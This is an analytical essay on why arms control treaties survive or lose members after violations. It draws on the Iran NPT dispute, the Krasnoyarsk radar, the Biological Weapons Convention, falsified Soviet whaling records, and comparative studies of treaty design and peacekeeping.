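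Verification may have contributed to Iran's threats in another way. Iranian critics say that information from inspections helped foreign governments spy on and attack the country's nuclear sites, though ABNA, which reports the accusation, gives no evidence for it. A government that believes the accusation has a reason to expel inspectors even if it has kept every rule, and the fear is hard to dispel during a war. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency couldn't demand access to attacked sites while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, an account on an opinion site.

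The other parties continued to press Iran within the treaty. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the report and either can veto any action. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency can't say how much remains. Iran still counts as a party to the treaty, but nobody can show that it is complying.

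### Exits that no violation explains

No documented violation explains two well-known American withdrawals. One was from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. When President Bush left the treaty, he cited threats from terrorists and smaller states, which perfect Russian compliance wouldn't have removed.

The other is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or Iran nuclear deal, of 2015. Iran accepted additional inspections and limits on its nuclear work, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, after failing to reopen the terms, and reimposed American sanctions. IAEA inspectors were then reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

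Favorable inspection reports didn't protect the deal from a president who objected to its terms. The reports also covered only what inspectors could check. Heinonen points out that the deal banned activities that could contribute to designing a nuclear explosive, but the parties had no agreed procedure for verifying that ban. An opponent could therefore accept every report about centrifuges and uranium and still say that Iran might be breaking the ban, although nobody had documented a breach.

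The United States left the deal before Iran broke it, and the American exit gave Iran a reason to stop complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, in May 2019, and in January 2020 it announced that none of them bound it any longer.

In the Board's record, 14 per cent of documented violations led to withdrawal, though the list is so short that the figure is uncertain. This is the share a forecaster needs after learning of a violation. People who start from famous collapses can easily overestimate the danger, because they look instead at the share of exits that followed a violation. That share is 43 per cent for seven exits since 2000: the United States from the ABM Treaty, the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and Open Skies; Russia from Open Skies and, by suspension, from New START; and North Korea from the NPT. In three of the seven, a documented violation came first and was a plausible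 cause.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty survived a serious violation long before the United States left it. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of each country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could also help guide defensive missiles. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of breaking the treaty, and the two governments argued about it for six years while the treaty remained in force. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and his government agreed to dismantle the radar.

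Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, compare the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, Iraq's resistance to disarmament after 1991 and North Korea's nuclear violations. Krasnoyarsk is the only one of the four cases that ended peacefully with the violation corrected. They credit the persistence of two American administrations in demanding the radar's removal, but think the Soviet Union might have held out longer if Mikhail Gorbachev hadn't come to power. The case shows that an agreement can survive a documented violation and recover from it, but it is weaker evidence that patience usually succeeds.

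It also shows the limits of deterrence by detection. A radar of that size is impossible to hide from satellites, so such a violation seemed very unlikely when the treaty was signed. According to Koch and colleagues, the Soviets expected the Americans to see it and assumed that the response would be tolerable. Iklé had described this gap between detection and response in 1961.

### The number of parties and the chance of repair

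Koch and colleagues conclude that compliance is generally easier to enforce in a two-party agreement than in a larger one. America's allies doubted that the Krasnoyarsk violation was serious, and if they had been parties to the ABM Treaty, they probably wouldn't have spent six years insisting that the radar be removed. Britain and France, which had to enforce Germany's disarmament, disagreed for much of the 1920s, and the German government exploited their differences.

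This is consistent with the legal rules, under which a breach can end a two-party treaty far more easily than a large one. One injured government can insist on repair in a two-party treaty, and can end the treaty if it doesn't get it, but it can do neither alone in a large one. After the Board's 2011 finding against Syria, for example, the Security Council took no action, Syria refused to discuss the other sites that interested the inspectors, and the NPT carried on with the case unresolved. Laura Holgate, a former American ambassador to the IAEA, says in Russia Matters' *Belfer Center's Inaugural Carnesale Convenings Probe the Future of Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (2026) that Russia works to weaken the agency's independence and its verification tools to protect Syria and Iran. Protection by a powerful state can thus make a violation safer to commit. It can also make the treaty more likely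 to survive the violation, because the violator has less reason to leave.

The number of parties can't explain everything. The ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty were both in effect agreements between two powers, but the ABM Treaty survived the building of a banned radar, while the INF Treaty collapsed over a banned missile. The two breaches differed in how easily a government could undo them. Everyone could watch a single radar come down, but destroying mobile missiles is harder to confirm and doesn't erase what engineers have learned from testing them. Libya's breach was also easy to repair, because Libya let other countries remove its enrichment equipment and weapons documents. North Korea froze a reactor, but it couldn't prove how much plutonium it had already separated without granting the access it had refused.

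A violator also has to want to repair the breach. Koch and colleagues think the most important factor may be how much each side has at stake. In three of their four cases, the violator generally cared more about continuing than the enforcers cared about stopping it. Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il believed their regimes' survival was at risk. The Soviet Union could give up a radar without endangering itself, and its leader wanted better relations with Washington. Technical reversibility and political willingness are hard to separate in so few cases, and governments probably find it easiest to undo the breaches they care about least.

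### Raising a complaint in private

The ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials could privately raise doubts about compliance. It handled some ambiguous cases well in the 1970s. The United States complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be using an air-defence radar to track missiles in tests, and the activity stopped. The Soviet Union complained about shelters over American missile silos, which could have hidden changes from satellites, and the United States altered them. Each side could address a complaint without admitting a violation.

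Krass considered such a commission perhaps the most important form of cooperation in verification. He wanted it to deal with ambiguities, misunderstandings and technical violations, and he thought governments should allege a violation only after it had had a full chance to work. Once they did, the dispute would pass to diplomats, or possibly to soldiers. The commission is therefore the first step in a graduated response, in which a government first asks questions privately, then accuses publicly, and only then resorts to sanctions or withdrawal.

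The commission had less success with Krasnoyarsk, because clarifying the rules could not make the radar legal. The INF Treaty's commission also failed to resolve the dispute over the Russian missile. A private forum is most useful when a government has made a mistake or tested an unclear rule and can stop without losing much, but it can do little about a programme that a government has deliberately chosen and means to keep.

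The IAEA also uses a graduated response, though it becomes public sooner. Romania and Libya admitted the violations, so the Board sent their cases to the Security Council only for information. It didn't report South Korea at all. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, noted at the same event as Holgate that NPT violations bring American sanctions and cutoffs of nuclear supplies. Governments can impose these penalties while they and the violator remain in the treaty, which helps explain why no accuser has left.

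In practice, the IAEA's Board decides whether to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The agency's founding statute says that the Board "shall" report it, while the standard safeguards agreement says that the Board "may" do so when the agency can't verify that a state hasn't diverted material. Heinonen acknowledges that the Board's choices could raise questions about whether it treats states consistently, and adds that weak or slow responses may lead some governments to think they can safely keep open the option of building a bomb.

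### How large must a violation be?

Krass argued for tolerating some breaches. Forty years of arms control had convinced him that the only politically workable standard of verification was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. He thought a standard based on treating all violations as equally important, or on reading a treaty like a commercial contract, would aggravate political tensions and then fail because of them.

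He had several reasons. Arms control governs a small part of a large military competition, so inspectors and satellites constantly find activities close to the limits of what the rules allow. Closer monitoring finds more of them, and too many ambiguous incidents undermine the confidence that verification should create. People also tend to interpret evidence according to what they already believe. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations had all reported good Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements, but the Reagan administration rejected those agreements on what Krass considered the same evidence. If small incidents can justify withdrawal, a change of president may be enough to end a treaty.

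It is hard to decide what counts as significant. Krass thought disputes about verification were often really about military doctrine. Someone who believes both arsenals are already far larger than necessary will see little harm in a few extra missiles, while someone who thinks small advantages matter in a crisis will see a lot. His standard doesn't settle that disagreement, but he wanted to bring it into the open so that people could argue about doctrine instead of satellite photographs.

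Critics of tolerance reply that a government that gets away with one breach will attempt another. Koch and colleagues cite Versailles as a warning. By 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing German disarmament. In the following decade they agreed more often, but mostly to do nothing, and the unresolved violations contributed significantly to the outbreak of the Second World War. Small breaches can also add up to a large one, even if none seems worth a crisis at the time. However, the victors had imposed Versailles on Germany, and Koch and colleagues find that governments are more likely to break agreements they were forced to accept, so Versailles is a weaker guide to treaties that both sides wanted.

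An invented example can show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that over ten years a treaty faces ten minor breaches and has a 10 per cent chance of a major one, and that a major breach leads to exit 60 per cent of the time. Under a strict policy each minor breach also has a 5 per cent chance of leading to exit. The chance that the treaty ends is then

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \times (1 - 0.1 \times 0.6) \approx 0.44$$

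Under a tolerant policy, minor breaches never lead to exit, but tolerating them encourages larger ones. If tolerance quadruples the chance of a major breach to 40 per cent, and a major breach has a 60 per cent chance of leading to exit, the chance of exit is $0.4 \times 0.6$, or 24 per cent. The treaty is more likely to survive than under the strict policy, although a major violation is four times as likely. The treaty would be as likely to end under either policy if tolerance raised the chance of a major breach to about 73 per cent.

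The comparison favours tolerance because it assumes that strictness doesn't discourage minor breaches. If strictness cut them from ten to four, the chance of exit under the strict policy would fall to about 23 per cent, and the tolerant treaty would be no more likely to survive and would have much worse compliance. Krass doubted that verification did much to discourage minor stretching of the rules. If he was right, being strict about small breaches mostly gives the parties more to quarrel about.

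The Krasnoyarsk radar doesn't fully fit either position. America's allies weren't convinced that one radar mattered much, and a government that applied Krass's standard might have let it stand. The Reagan and Bush administrations insisted on its removal and got it without giving up the treaty. For six years they used the prospect of future agreements as pressure instead of treating the violation as a reason to leave. Krass's warning applies mainly to governments that treat every violation as grounds for withdrawal, and a government can insist that a violation be corrected without doing that.

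## Why do treaties without verification last, and what does their survival show?

The Soviet Union dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar after American satellites spotted it and two US administrations insisted on its removal. Governments worried about biological weapons have rarely had such visible evidence. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring these weapons but allows research for defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), the convention has no independent means of verification or enforcement. Parties promise to consult one another about problems and are supposed to file annual reports on their biological work, but no inspectorate checks the reports.

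Governments stayed in the convention even after learning of violations, in one case from the violator's own president. This suggests that the convention didn't last because violations stayed hidden, as we would expect if exposing them ends treaties.

### Accusations without exits

President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, and pressed the Soviet Union to do the same. The convention took effect in 1975 with both countries as parties, but the Soviet Union kept running an offensive programme. The United States first formally accused it of violating the convention in January 1984. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the programme had existed.

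The US State Department (2025) concludes in its annual compliance report that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and still has an offensive programme, in violation of the convention. The department's public evidence is fairly thin. Russia is renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons. It has never revealed its military sites in its annual reports, where it writes that there is "nothing new to declare", and it has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme.

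The department also finds North Korea in violation. North Korea told the other parties in 1990 that it had nothing relevant to report and hasn't filed a report since. For China and Iran, the department reports "concerns", a weaker charge. It thinks China ran an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, but lacks the information to say whether China destroyed it. It also has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from forbidden work.

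According to the Arms Control Association, an American compliance report covering 2002 and 2003 named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological arms: the current four plus Cuba and Syria. The list may be shorter now because two governments gave up weapons or programs, because the earlier suspicions were wrong, or because officials want stronger evidence before accusing anyone. Outsiders have no inspection records to help them tell which explanation is right.

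Russia also accuses the United States of setting up laboratories in Ukraine that break the convention, which Ukraine denies. In March 2022 the UN said it had no data on any violation, and that November the Security Council rejected a Russian resolution to create a commission of inquiry, Kommersant reports. In September 2026 Russia was still complaining that the United States and Ukraine hadn't answered its questions.

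### Twenty-five years of talks about verification

The parties spent almost seven years negotiating a protocol to strengthen enforcement of the convention. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the 200-page draft, arguing that it wouldn't protect anyone against covert violations but could endanger American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks collapsed, and even close American allies criticised the decision.

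The Obama administration didn't revive the talks. In 2009 Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, told the other parties that a government could easily disguise a weapons programme as legitimate work, and that a protocol would not provide meaningful verification. The United States had made the most prominent accusations under the convention, yet it had now twice declined an inspection system for it. These positions can be consistent, because if inspectors would probably find nothing at a guilty laboratory, their clean report would help the violator.

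In 2022 the parties put verification back on the agenda by setting up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). Verification was one of seven topics before the group when it met in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). A year later delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of a draft report, including almost all of the sub-paragraphs on what future discussions of verification might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The delegates have therefore mostly agreed on what to discuss, but they are still far from agreeing to inspections.

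The remaining text may be the hardest to agree on. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The group works by consensus. Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States suspects both of breaking the convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group scheduled its final session for 7–11 December 2026.

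Individual delegates were already wondering whether another forum might be better for the work. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as an alternative. He doesn't mention anyone wanting to leave the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Why nobody left the convention

Most governments haven't acted on the American accusations, partly because they doubt the evidence. The United States relies largely on secret intelligence, and in the 1980s it failed to persuade many friendly governments of its "Yellow Rain" charges. But doubt can't explain why a government that is sure of a violation stays in the convention. The United States has considered Moscow in breach for more than 40 years, and Yeltsin's admission removed any doubt about the Soviet period. In 2024 the State Department imposed new sanctions on Russian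 organisations linked to chemical and biological weapons, but it didn't raise Russia's breach of the convention with Moscow.

The United States more likely stayed because leaving would gain it nothing it wants. It had given up biological weapons before the treaty existed, and it keeps the right to do defensive research. By contrast, when the INF Treaty ended, the Pentagon was already working on a missile of the banned range. A government that doesn't want biological weapons has no use for the military response Iklé recommended, and it can respond in other ways without leaving the treaty.

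The number of parties also matters. Under the INF Treaty, the United States received only Russia's restraint in return for its own, and a Russian violation took that away. A Russian violation of the Biological Weapons Convention leaves the commitments of 187 other parties in place, and an American exit might weaken those commitments.

Parties also have to do very little to remain members, even if they are violating the treaty. They don't have to admit inspectors or open their laboratories, and North Korea has gone 36 years without filing a report. A violator that withdrew would have to give notice and state its reasons, and other governments would probably conclude that it intended to arm. Remaining a member therefore helps a government conceal a secret programme.

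North Korea joined both the Biological Weapons Convention and the NPT in the 1980s and, in the American view, violated both. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT after inspectors demanded access to its nuclear sites. Nobody could demand access under the Biological Weapons Convention, and North Korea is still a party to it. This is some of the best evidence that verification can drive a determined violator out of a treaty. But the two weapons serve different purposes. A nuclear arsenal deters other countries only if they know about it, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. It had much less to gain from revealing a biological weapon, so it might have stayed in the convention even if inspectors had come.

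Most parties probably don't want biological weapons at all. CBW Events observes that these weapons haven't spread in the way many commentators feared, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. Critics of the convention lend this view some indirect support. Spring (1999), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, argued that it was relatively easy to build and keep a militarily significant stockpile of biological weapons, and that the lack of verification had let the Soviet Union cheat at will. If he was right, dozens of governments could have done the same. Unless a great many have hidden it well, something other than fear of detection must have held them back. The weapons may have been of little use to them, and the convention deserves credit only if its ban is what restrained them.

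### Soviet whaling

Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to judge because nobody outside Russia has a full account of the Soviet programme. Whaling is more informative because researchers later recovered much of the true record and could compare it with what the Soviet Union had declared.

Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946, and it came into force in 1948. Its members formed the International Whaling Commission, which set catch limits, seasons and minimum sizes and fully protected some species. Each country reported its own catches. Soviet whalers began breaking the rules on a large scale in the year the convention took effect. *Too Much Is Never Enough*, by Ivashchenko and Clapham, compares the declared catches with the actual ones.

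| Soviet catch | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin whales, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All whales, Antarctic, 1946–86 | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| Right whales, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
| All whales, North Pacific, 1948–79 | 169,615 | 194,177 |

Soviet catches in the two oceans total 532,513 whales, of which the Soviet Union reported 355,383. The exact totals are uncertain. Ivashchenko and Clapham put the number killed at 534,119 elsewhere in the same article, and Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell give a minimum of 190,183 for the North Pacific in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*.

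The difference of about 177,000 understates the deception, because the Soviet Union also reported whales it hadn't caught, mostly from species it was allowed to hunt. Added up species by species, the full table shows about 190,000 catches it hid and 13,000 it invented. Whalers also lied about the sex and length of whales they did report, so even correct totals can hide false records.

The fleets usually carried inspectors, but these were Soviet officials. According to *Soviet illegal whaling* (2011), they mostly helped the whalers meet production targets and ignored illegal catches. Whalers who met their targets earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and the ministry often set the next year's target at whatever they had just achieved. In 1968 inspectors on one fleet, the *Dalniy Vostok*, tried to stop the killing of undersized sperm whales and nursing females. At one point captains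 trying to avoid the females caught nothing for three days. Moscow sent contradictory telegrams, one condemning illegal catches and another suggesting a higher target. The inspectors eventually received instructions to cooperate in fulfilling the plan.

Other governments had reason to be suspicious. Around 1960 the Soviet Union promised to take no more than 20 per cent of the Antarctic catch, then doubled its Antarctic fleets to four, although two could easily have caught its share. In the 1962–63 season it took about 34 per cent. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people at the commission knew about illegal Soviet whaling but probably not its scale. They find no official discussion of why the Soviet Union needed the extra ships. Some other members had their own reasons to avoid the subject. Japan was falsifying its sperm whale data too, on a smaller scale, and the Netherlands opposed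 almost any cut in the catch for years.

The whaling convention did lose members in this period, but for a different reason. The whaling countries couldn't agree on how to divide the catch, so Norway and the Netherlands left for a few years, as did Japan, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham. All three were back by the time the five main whaling countries settled their shares in 1962.

The full story came out after the Cold War, when the Russian scientist Alexey Yablokov told a conference of 1,500 marine mammal researchers what the Soviet whaling fleets had done. Berzin's *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* describes the speech as, in effect, "a national confession". *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016) explains that researchers could then correct most of the figures, largely because some Soviet biologists had kept secret records.

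Russians disclosed both the whaling and the weapons programme after the Soviet government responsible for them had ceased to exist. The Soviet Union had stopped whaling in 1987, so by then there was no Soviet fleet to punish and little reason for anyone to leave the whaling convention. Without verification, violations may come to light mainly after a change of government, when the new leaders can blame the old ones and the other parties have less to fear. A treaty can survive such late exposure more easily, but much of the damage has been done by then.

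### What observers changed

Norway proposed international observers for whaling ships in 1954, but the commission didn't introduce them until 1972. The Soviet Union caused much of the delay. It refused to discuss observers while Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention. After they returned, it wanted to wait until governments had ratified the agreement on catch shares. It also proposed that only observers from communist countries board Soviet ships, and later demanded a new division of the catch before it would accept the scheme. The Soviet Union could raise these objections inside the commission because it was a member, which gave a violator another good reason to stay.

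In a secret report from the 1961–62 season, a decade before international inspection began, Soviet experts predicted that it would force their country's Antarctic whaling fleets to give up all their illegal catches. The report cited figures from a meeting in Moscow showing that these catches made up 60 per cent of the whales the fleets killed. Governments rarely leave written evidence that inspection would change their behaviour.

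The forecast was roughly right. Ivashchenko and Clapham say that large-scale illegal catches stopped when observers arrived in 1972, though some Soviet fleets continued to falsify data for a few more years. It helped that by then the Soviet Union had already retired two of its fleets and whales had become scarce. Still, the timing and the secret report suggest that observers reduced cheating. The Soviet Union remained in the convention after they came aboard. It could do so because it still had some legal whaling to do and the observers weren't there to investigate the previous 24 years.

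### What survival was worth

For much of its first quarter-century, the whaling convention did little to protect whales from Soviet fleets. A senior officer on one factory ship told his crew, "We should leave a desert behind us." Two fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in Antarctic waters in two seasons, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed because too few whales were left. In the eastern North Pacific, Soviet whalers probably killed most of the remaining right whales. One estimate puts that population at 30 animals.

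In at least one case the convention made things worse, because its members trusted false information. Soviet fleets were killing large numbers of female sperm whales in the North Pacific but reporting them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males. It lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift some of the hunting onto females, which are smaller. But females were already the more depleted sex. Without any Soviet data, the members might have made a better decision.

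Full Soviet compliance wouldn't have saved every population either, because the commission set catch limits too high for years, against the advice of most of its own scientists. But because the convention was still in force, its members could add observers in 1972 and agree in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. Those improvements are the best argument for keeping an agreement in force even when members violate it, though they came too late for some populations.

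The Biological Weapons Convention may have been worth more than the whaling agreement while members cheated, because one violator can't use up what the others are protecting. Each whale that a Soviet ship killed illegally was gone for everyone, whereas a secret Soviet weapons laboratory, though dangerous, didn't undo another country's decision not to build one. The convention also gives governments an agreed rule to cite when they accuse each other. But it hasn't yet been repaired as observers repaired the whaling agreement, and 25 years have passed since the proposed verification protocol failed.

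Survival is weak evidence of compliance in both cases. Suppose an unverified treaty has a 95 per cent chance of lasting another decade if everyone complies and a 93 per cent chance if someone is secretly cheating. If an observer initially gives full compliance a 50 per cent probability, seeing the treaty last the decade should raise that to only 50.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever violators and honest parties are about equally willing to stay in the treaty.

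### Exits from the naval treaty and the landmine ban

Some agreements with little or no verification have lost members. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and provided for no inspections. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later.

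Spring blames the treaty's failure on governments that didn't honour its terms and on the lack of any means to enforce them. His examples don't fit that explanation well. He describes how the other powers went on building cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the treaty didn't limit the number of these ships, so they were using a gap in the rules. Japan did cheat on a related rule, which capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons, by building several heavier ones and understating their weight. But Japan left because it wanted naval equality with the United States and Britain, which the treaty denied it, and not because that cheating was exposed. By 1934 it had already seized Manchuria and was preparing for a larger role in Asia.

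The landmine withdrawals of 2025 had even less to do with cheating. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids anti-personnel mines, has no standing inspectorate and relies mainly on the parties' annual reports, although the parties can vote to send a fact-finding mission if they suspect a violation. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving, and Finland announced soon afterwards that it intended to leave too. All five countries notified the United Nations that summer, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

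The five governments said that the military threat from Russia had grown, and they wanted to be free to mine their borders. Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine, but it wasn't violating the treaty because it never joined. The closest thing to an exposed violation concerned Ukraine, a party to the treaty, which the United States agreed in late 2024 to supply with anti-personnel mines. The five governments didn't give that as their reason for leaving. About 160 other countries, most of them far from Russia, remain in the treaty.

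In both cases a government left because it wanted to do openly what the treaty forbade. Japan couldn't have hidden a fleet of extra battleships for long, and a minefield deters an invader better if the invader knows about it. Soviet whalers and weapons scientists could work in secret, which suited them better than leaving. A treaty without verification is therefore most likely to keep its violators when the forbidden activity is both easy to hide and more useful hidden. Inspection takes away the option to violate the treaty secretly. Once inspected, the Soviet whaling fleets mostly complied, while North Korea eventually left the NPT.

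## What do comparisons across many agreements show?

North Korea and the Soviet whaling fleets reacted to inspection in opposite ways, and single cases can't show which reaction is more common. A few researchers have compared larger sets of agreements. In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, a master's thesis at the University of Denver, Budlong (2021) found that lacking a verification regime is sufficient, though not necessary, for an arms control agreement to last a long time. This seems to support the idea that verification shortens treaties.

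### The Denver thesis

Budlong started with the political scientist Sarah Kreps's list of 48 arms control agreements since 1945 and kept the 29 that had entered into force. She recorded whether each one had a body for settling disputes, a verification regime, at least one nuclear-armed member and a mechanism for transferring technology. Seventeen had no verification regime. She counted an agreement as long-lived if it had lasted more than 24 years.

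Her method, qualitative comparative analysis, identifies combinations of features that go with an outcome. The researcher marks each feature as present or absent and groups cases with the same combination in one row of a "truth table", which records whether that combination leads to the outcome. Software then removes features that make no difference. For example, if agreements with a nuclear-armed member last with or without verification, the software removes verification from the explanation for those agreements. A feature is sufficient if the outcome occurs whenever the feature is present, and necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. The method suits small sets of cases and allows different combinations to lead to the same outcome, but it doesn't show how easily a pattern could have arisen by chance.

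Budlong's final formula is

$$dsb + {-vfy} + mbr \leftrightarrow dur$$

In this method a plus sign normally means "or", so under the formula an agreement lasts if it has a dispute settlement body, lacks verification, or has a nuclear-armed member. An agreement fails all three conditions only if it has verification but no dispute settlement body and no nuclear-armed member. According to the thesis's appendix, the only such agreement is Mongolia's single-country nuclear-weapon-free zone. Budlong dates it to 2000, so by 2021 it could not have lasted more than 24 years. The finding about verification thus appears to rest on one agreement that was too young to qualify as long.

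The other short agreements have the same problem. By Budlong's dates, all seven took effect in 1997 or later, and she counted all of them as still in force, so none was short because it had ended. The INF Treaty and the ABM Treaty, which both ended after about 30 years, counted as long. Her outcome measure therefore separates older agreements from newer ones and gives almost no information about what makes an agreement end.

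Comparing her two most common combinations of features doesn't show unverified agreements lasting longer either. Six of the nine agreements with a nuclear-armed member and none of the other features were long, compared with seven of the eight that had a nuclear-armed member, verification and a dispute settlement body. The figure of seven depends on Budlong's decision to treat an agreement as still in force if a later one replaced it. Without that rule, the first strategic arms agreement of 1972 (a five-year freeze) and START I (which expired after 15 years) would both count as short. Five of the eight verified agreements would then be long, a share close to the six out of nine for the unverified group.

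The categories are also broad. Agreements that rely on satellites and agreements with inspectors at factory gates both count as verified. The unverified group includes the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, two voluntary clubs of exporting countries that had lasted 47 and 46 years. Their members coordinate export rules and don't limit one another's arsenals, so they have fewer reasons to leave. Budlong accepts that her method can't show that a lack of verification makes agreements last, and she recommends that others use a different one.

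Budlong also suggests that there may be an ideal amount of verification. She cites *Governing Insecurity* (2019), for which Reddie built a dataset to test how the design of arms control agreements affects compliance. She quotes him as saying that agreements with no verification are at substantial risk of non-compliance, and so are the most stringent ones, which allow challenge inspections of suspected sites. Too much verification might provoke disputes over technicalities, as some lawyers feared in 1990. But governments may also insist on challenge inspections when they expect the other side to cheat, and stricter inspectors find violations that would otherwise go unrecorded. Either would produce the same pattern even if challenge inspections improved behaviour.

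### Observers and troops after wars

Budlong recommends hazard analysis, which deals with young agreements properly. The hazard is the probability that an agreement ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. A treaty still in force after 20 years adds 20 years without an ending to the data, and nobody has to classify it as long-lived or short-lived. The researcher can then test whether agreements with a particular feature have a higher or lower yearly risk of ending, holding other features constant.

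Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, used this method to study how long peace lasts after a war. Strong ceasefire agreements might have no effect of their own if the belligerents who sign them are the ones who would keep the peace anyway. To test this, she controlled for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was, the two sides' relative capabilities and other conditions that affect the chances of peace. Stronger agreements still went with longer peace. The measures that mattered included demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by outside powers, peacekeeping, and joint commissions for settling disputes.

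Only some of this evidence concerns verification. A guarantee threatens whoever restarts the war. A demilitarized zone keeps the armies apart, which makes accidental clashes less likely and leaves more time to react to an attack. Both could work without inspectors. Peacekeeping can include monitoring, but it often also puts soldiers between the two sides.

Fortna separated these roles better in her later work on civil wars. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna 2004) examined 115 civil wars between 1944 and 1997. International peacekeepers deployed after 41 of them. Overall, their presence cut the risk of another war by more than 55 per cent.

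| Type of mission | What it adds | Reduction in the risk of another war |
|---|---|---|
| Observers | Monitoring and reporting | About 81 per cent |
| Traditional peacekeeping | Lightly armed troops between the sides | About 86 per cent |
| Multidimensional | Civilian tasks, such as organising elections | More than half |
| Enforcement | Force, without needing the parties' consent | Just under half |

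Observers did almost as well as traditional peacekeepers, which suggests that monitoring can keep the peace without many soldiers. The four estimates were jointly statistically significant, but only one was significant on its own, so the gap between 81 and 86 per cent means very little. The observers' figure may also partly reflect both sides' consent, since belligerents who agree to admit observers may already be more willing to stop fighting.

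Fortna also found that missions with the parties' consent tended to go to the harder cases, especially wars that had ended in a stalemate. Peace is usually stable after a decisive victory, and those cases rarely get peacekeepers. Simply comparing countries with and without peacekeepers would therefore underestimate how much the peacekeepers helped. A comparison of verified and unverified treaties could likewise underestimate the benefit of verification if states tend to verify the treaties that are harder to sustain.

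Fortna's results are good evidence that observers can calm suspicions and stop incidents from escalating. But they hardly test the claim that exposing a secret violation drives a party out of a treaty, because everyone can see the war that ends a peace, while a treaty may end after a violation that only monitoring revealed.

### European arms control

Fortna was less hopeful about agreements dealing only with arms control, writing in a later book that they "do not help maintain the peace". Lippert (2025) quotes this conclusion in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, a Leiden University thesis. Lippert applies qualitative comparative analysis to 22 European agreements that limited non-nuclear forces between rivals, from the settlements after the First World War to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine in 2015.

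Lippert scored each agreement's success from 0 to 1, based on how many years it had been in effect, whether the parties were still carrying it out, and whether they had gone to war with each other and why. Thirteen agreements were fully successful, five partly successful and four complete failures. He compared these scores with four features: delegation of authority to an outside state or body, limits on a country's whole arsenal, demilitarization of a particular area, and rivalry between great powers.

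No single feature was necessary for success or failure. Every agreement with one of three combinations of features succeeded, but these combinations covered only about half of the success in the data. Two of them involved delegation without a great-power rivalry. The third covered four agreements from between the world wars that demilitarized places such as Spitsbergen, the Åland Islands and the Turkish straits. These agreements had little or no delegation but mostly lasted. One of the two routes to failure was national limits between great-power rivals, without delegation or a demilitarized area.

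Delegation is the closest thing in the study to verification. In a simple count, eight of the ten agreements with substantial delegation were fully successful, compared with five of the other 12. But six of those ten date from 1992 or later, and Lippert warns that some agreements may look successful only because they are new.

Delegation is also a poor measure of inspection. Lippert scores the INF Treaty zero on delegation because American and Soviet inspectors worked for their own governments. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, also scores zero, although it too let the parties inspect each other. Both treaties therefore fall into the same combination as two agreements without inspectors, the London naval treaties of the 1930s and the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935.

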